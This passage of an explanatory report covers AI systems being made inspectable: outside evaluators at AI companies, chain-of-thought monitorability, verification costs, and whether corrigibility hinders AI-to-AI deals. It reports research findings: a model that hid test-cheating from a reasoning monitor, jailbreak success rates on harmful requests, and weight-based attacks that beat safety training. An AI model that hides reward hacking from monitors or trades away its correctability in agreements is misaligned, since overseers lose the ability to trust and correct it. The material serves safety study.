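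An AI system that decides for itself whether to be inspected may disclose more than its owner wants. An agent negotiating a purchase, for example, could get a quicker deal by revealing its owner's budget. The system could also build a readable successor, as Clifton suggests, which would stay open to inspection for as long as it lasted. This would count as a choice by both the system and its owner only if the owner had approved it.

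A government could overrule both the company and its AI system. It could require inspections as part of a treaty, or forbid the company from showing its weights to a foreign rival even if the company and the system wanted to. The system would then face the penalty for silence even though its owner had no say. But a rival that knew about the ban would have no reason to treat the silence as bad news, just as clients pay more for a silent agent when they know it may be unable to disclose.

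### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies now decide who may examine their AI systems, and two gave outsiders much closer access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers; Goodfire, which analyzes models' internals; and Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior.

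Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason for this arrangement that closely resembles the one in the weak-point example. The company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. So it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and some of the evidence.

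The terms differ between Anthropic and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic has no veto over the team's publications. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more limited arrangement at OpenAI.

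| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Limited to what the assessment needs, such as selected models and training data |
| **What the company can remove from reports** | Information that is not public | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
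| **What the evaluators can say about removals** | Whether there were any, and whether important findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions |

The first results show how much can remain hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it.

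The evaluators still reached a partly unfavorable conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on this, much as two AI systems using a secure box would have to trust the box.

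The right to report removals matters because without it, readers could not tell a deleted finding from one that never existed, and so could not draw conclusions from its absence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a similar rule from Apollo Research's agreement. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Readers often still will not know whether the missing information was embarrassing or just commercially valuable.

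The first companies to disclose also seem to have set the standard for others. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators employee-like access and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising the same. That month, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, which would give them considerable influence over any standards that emerge.

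Critics then judged OpenAI by the promise it had made in response to Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared to offer much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed the program and its choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

Besides facing pressure from a competitor, companies had promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling that promise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an even earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models. The sequence of events fits the unraveling argument, but it does not show whether companies acted out of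 fear of looking worse than a rival, government pressure or a sincere interest in safety.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, and that METR's staff have close social ties to the people they evaluate. A company that can end an inspection at any time has not bound itself to disclose bad news later. If it ended one, the public would notice and suspect the worst, but the company could blame security or a dispute over terms. The companies are better protected than the public, since they can remove confidential information before a report appears.

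The inspectors in these arrangements are human organizations that do not compete with the companies they examine. Contracts bind them, and they would lose future work if they leaked what they saw. Two rival AI systems inspecting each other would each benefit from the other's secrets, and might have no court to enforce a contract. They would need code that enforced their agreement, or a sealed machine that both trusted, to get the protection that Anthropic and OpenAI get from a contract.

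## The competitive cost of being inspectable

Even a developer that could get ideal terms for an inspection might prefer to build a system nobody can inspect, because a readable system may be less capable, slower, easier for rivals to copy, and easier for hostile parties to attack. Some of these disadvantages arise even if no partner ever inspects the system, and they add to the worse bargains that a readable agent may have to accept.

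### Building a model that others can read

The largest measured competitive disadvantage comes from making the network itself readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI with most weights set to zero, so that each part of the network connected to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could follow a few of them step by step, which took about a day's work for each.

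The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Better software and training methods could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the model in the *AuditBench* experiments has 70 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes the same trade-off and the same difficulty with size.

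Leskelä discusses a more hopeful argument, that many different models can do a given task equally well, so some are probably easy to understand. This may be true of a program that predicts one thing from a table of data, but Leskelä doubts that it extends to general intelligence, especially where systems compete and computing is scarce.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

Another AI system could also predict what a model will do by reading its written reasoning. A developer gives up much less by keeping this reasoning informative than by redesigning the network. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models of different sizes at the same level of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and a monitor could learn more about the small model's behavior from its reasoning. The small model needed more computing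 to produce an answer, and switching to it meant a small loss of ability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the "monitorability tax".

Developers also have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because every word takes computing power to produce. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Its score for complete and understandable reasoning on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it to write reasoning that revealed more about its answers, which recovered 56.3% of the lost score but gave up 19.8% of the savings in length. The trade-off was worse on competition mathematics, where the model recovered 23.6% of the lost score and gave up 27.5% of the savings.

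A developer that wants readable reasoning also has to accept limits on training. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues produced such a model, which often passed the programming tests it could see but failed hidden ones. A monitor that read its reasoning caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After their corrective training, the monitor caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. The share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, so in this case more readable reasoning came with better performance.

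Other limits may become a greater competitive disadvantage as the alternatives improve. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing models to work through longer texts in training can improve their performance while hindering gains in monitorability. Some researchers have also built models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), these models need far fewer reasoning steps but still perform worse than models that reason in writing. A developer that insists on written reasoning therefore currently gives up speed. If the performance gap closes, better performance will no longer offset that loss.

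### Copying

An inspector that receives all the weights can run the model, so a single careless inspection could give away everything the developer paid for in training. More limited access leaks the weights more slowly, but it can still be a cheap way to copy a model. By Solberg's estimates, the roughly 20,000 Sable proofs that would leak a secret model's weights would cost only about $1,300 to generate.

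Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. A full record of its reasoning gives them more to learn from than its answers alone. How much they would gain from an inspection is hard to estimate, because it depends on how many examples they see and how far behind they are.

Some companies already keep full reasoning from outsiders. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's figures, compared the readability of several companies' models. It left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, for which outside developers could see only summaries of the reasoning. Whatever the reason for this policy, it also prevents a rival's system from reading the full reasoning.

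### Attacks with and without the weights

People who want a model to break its own rules can try different wordings, or they can use its weights to calculate which changes to a request bring it closer to complying. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the two approaches on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded:

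| | Using the weights | Another model rewrites the request | Standard rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters** | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| **Qwen2.5, 3 billion** | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| **Qwen2.5, 7 billion** | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| **Qwen3, 4 billion** | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| **The same with extra safety training** | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Access to the weights did not help the attackers here. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack that used the weights needed about ten times as much computation as the rewriting attack to reach a 50% success rate. But these are small models that are easy to attack from outside, and ten attempts is a tight limit for a method that improves a request gradually. The last two rows are more worrying for a developer because extra safety training made the model harder to attack with words alone but easier to attack with the weights. Defenses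 that work against outsiders may therefore fail against an inspector.

A simple comparison of open and closed models can exaggerate the danger of releasing weights. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on language models, tried the same attacks on both kinds, using none that relied on access to the weights. The attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time against open-weight models and 26.5% against closed ones. But they produced harmful answers that the models would not otherwise have given at almost the same rate, 21.2% and 20.4%. Most of the gap came from requests that the open models would have answered without any attack, which probably reflects how their developers trained them.

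Understanding how a model works can help an attacker more than having its weights. Gao and colleagues worked out how one of their sparse models counted brackets and used this to correctly predict which inputs would confuse it. The same attack worked on ordinary models of similar ability. Studying a readable model can therefore make a similar system easier to attack, even if that system's developer never let anyone inspect it.

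An inspector that keeps a copy can also practice attacks on it in private indefinitely. A company can detect and block repeated attacks through its own service, but it cannot see what happens on a rival's machines.

### Computing spent on verification

Attested hardware adds the least overhead of any way to show which program is running. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of 1–3% in well-configured systems, but they work for a confidential-computing company. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a separate check, found losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips. These losses shrank as the chips handled more requests at once and as the requests got longer.

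Cryptographic proofs take far more computing, but at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per message, proving 50 messages in a negotiation would cost only $3.20. The proof also requires a whole-number version of the model, which is slightly weaker. For the two Qwen3 models that Solberg tested, this version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a test of general knowledge and within 1.7 on school mathematics.

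Proofs about training are becoming practical for small models too. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), generating a proof for one 512-token challenge took 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, 8.3 times as long as for a model about a hundredth of its size. Proving time therefore grew much more slowly than model size.

Judging whether a system's reasoning is informative may take more effort than proving which system produced it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) used about 3,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips and 2,000 on its newer B200 chips for its experiments. It showed that a monitor can miss what influenced a model even when the model had to write out its reasoning to do the task. A developer could therefore spend resources keeping its system's reasoning readable and still have little evidence to show a partner that the reasoning is informative.

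### Coordination as a competitive advantage

By contrast, Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that the ability to coordinate with other AI systems is probably an important part of being competitive. If so, a safety method that prevents a system from joining agreements will put developers who use it at a disadvantage, even if it leaves the system just as capable.

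Dai's example is corrigibility. A corrigible system lets people shut it down or change how it works, and so do its successors. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not, and they consider merging. If A's owner can change the successor, the owner could remove B's goals from it, so B refuses. If nobody can change the successor, A has given up the property its owner wanted. Dai concludes that A could not merge with B, or even with a system that was corrigible in a different way.

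A treaty between A and B has a similar weakness, because B can check A's program but A's owner may rewrite it later. Of the two parts of corrigibility, shutdown threatens the treaty less than modification does. An owner who shuts A down deprives B of whatever A still owed it, but an owner who can only do that cannot turn A against B. A and B could also agree that any change to either system's treaty obligations needs both owners' approval. The owners would then keep a good deal of control, though less than full corrigibility gives them.

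The main objection to Dai's argument is that free-riders can enjoy the gains of cooperation without its burdens. Dai replies that cooperation can come with a way to ensure it is mutual. This works for gains that the members can keep to themselves. For example, two readable systems can refuse to trade with a third that hides its code, but they cannot easily keep it from benefiting from a peace that they made sacrifices to secure.

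Suppose that a peace agreement among many readable systems is worth 20 to each of them, and that each loses 3 by being readable. If a system that stays out still gets 18 of the 20, joining brings it only 2 more, which is less than the loss of 3. Each system would therefore rather stay out, although each would be better off by 17 if all of them joined than if none did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma about whether to become readable, and inspection cannot solve it because it arises before any system can be inspected.

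### When inspectability pays

Let *g* be the extra gain from a deal that is possible only with inspection, excluding anything outsiders would also get. Let *s* be the share of a system's partners that can verify it, and *c* the cost of being inspectable, averaged over all its partners. Inspectability is worthwhile if *s* × *g* is greater than *c*.

Inspectability has a cost *c* with every partner, because it makes the model slower or weaker, but the gain *g* comes only from partners that can make use of the inspection. With invented values of 20 for *g* and 3 for *c*, at least 15% of partners must be able to verify the system for inspectability to break even. If each verification also takes 5 from the gain, *g* falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 20%.

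The measured costs of inspectability differ so much that whether it pays for itself depends on the method. Suppose that computing accounts for 50 of a system's expenses per partner. Hardware attestation that reduces speed by 3% adds about 1.5, which deals worth 20 each would cover if 8% of partners could verify it. A sparse model that needs 100 times as much computing adds 4,950, which those deals could not cover even if every partner could verify it. The cost of readable reasoning is somewhere in between, probably much closer to that of attestation.

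The share of partners able to verify a system is likely to start low. Continuing with a gain of 20 and a cost of 3, suppose it doubles every year from 5%:

| | Share able to verify | Gain per partner | Cost per partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 5% | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| **Year 2** | 10% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| **Year 3** | 20% | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| **Year 4** | 40% | 8 | 3 | +5 |

A system that becomes inspectable in the first year gains 3 in total over four years, while one that waits until the third year gains 6. The later system may also have better tools, and if these reduce its cost to 2, it gains 8. In a close race, the early adopter might not survive its first two years, and would then gain nothing.

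If every developer reasons this way, the share never rises and waiting brings no benefit. Two outcomes are then stable, one where no systems are readable and one where most partners can verify one another, because no developer wants its system to be the only exception.

Adoption could still start among systems that deal with each other often, because whether a system benefits depends on the share of its own partners and business that is readable, rather than the share of all AI systems. If 30% of A's business is with B, and both become readable together, A gains 6 and loses 3 from the first year. The same is true of B if it depends on A as heavily. This would favor the groups of similar systems that Leskelä expects, since their members could also verify one another more easily. Systems that wait also risk losing the most valuable positions to early members, such as being the only trusted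 link between two groups.

### Lowering the cost

A system can avoid much of the competitive disadvantage by making only part of itself inspectable. It could send a short program to a neutral arena and leave its main model closed. It could also use a smaller model with longer reasoning only for the negotiations that require it, since Guan and colleagues note that the amount of reasoning is currently chosen at deployment. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could train a sparse model to mirror an ordinary model's computations on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, rather than replace the ordinary model. Their experiments with this idea are preliminary, and a rival would have to trust that the sparse model matched the original accurately.

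Another option is to prove one property and reveal nothing else. A house buyer's agent could prove that the buyer can afford the asking price without revealing the most the buyer would pay. This kind of proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, takes computing power to produce, but it gives a rival no weights to copy or study and keeps the agent's bargaining limits hidden. It can verify a bank balance, but it cannot yet verify that an agent is acting in good faith. The other side also has to know which property to ask about, because everything else stays hidden.

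Less thorough proofs require less computation. *FlashProve-Next* leaves a company's normal system unchanged and proves only a random sample of its computation. By default, it may accept an answer even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by about 6.6. The default setting could expose a company that secretly switched to a cheaper model, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty that a single altered message could violate.

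The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), funded by a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is working on proofs that reveal only what a deal requires. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a plan for attestations that would tie data to its source and proofs that would combine those attestations into evidence without revealing the data. In the centre's example, a bank might sign a supplier's accounts and a meter might sign the supplier's emissions readings. The supplier's agent could then prove to a manufacturer that both met the manufacturer's requirements while keeping the figures secret.

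This would avoid most of the disadvantages of readability, because the supplier's agent could run on any model, however opaque. But it would establish less, since the manufacturer would learn that the supplier is solvent today but not whether its agent will keep a promise next year. CCTI also plans to develop ways for agents to prove their reasoning, which would come closer to mutual inspection but is much harder. CCTI's central claim, that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that people or other AI systems would not, is still a hypothesis.

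The grant is part of a program with a budget of nearly £50 million, described in ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The program also pays for open-source agents and components for tasks such as negotiation and verifiable reporting. ARIA expects this infrastructure to let agents deal securely with more parties. Free, shared tools could therefore reduce each system's cost and raise the share of partners able to verify it. In the example above, reducing the cost from 3 to 1 lowers the break-even share from 15% to 5%, so a system that adopted in the first year would break even at once instead of losing money for two years.
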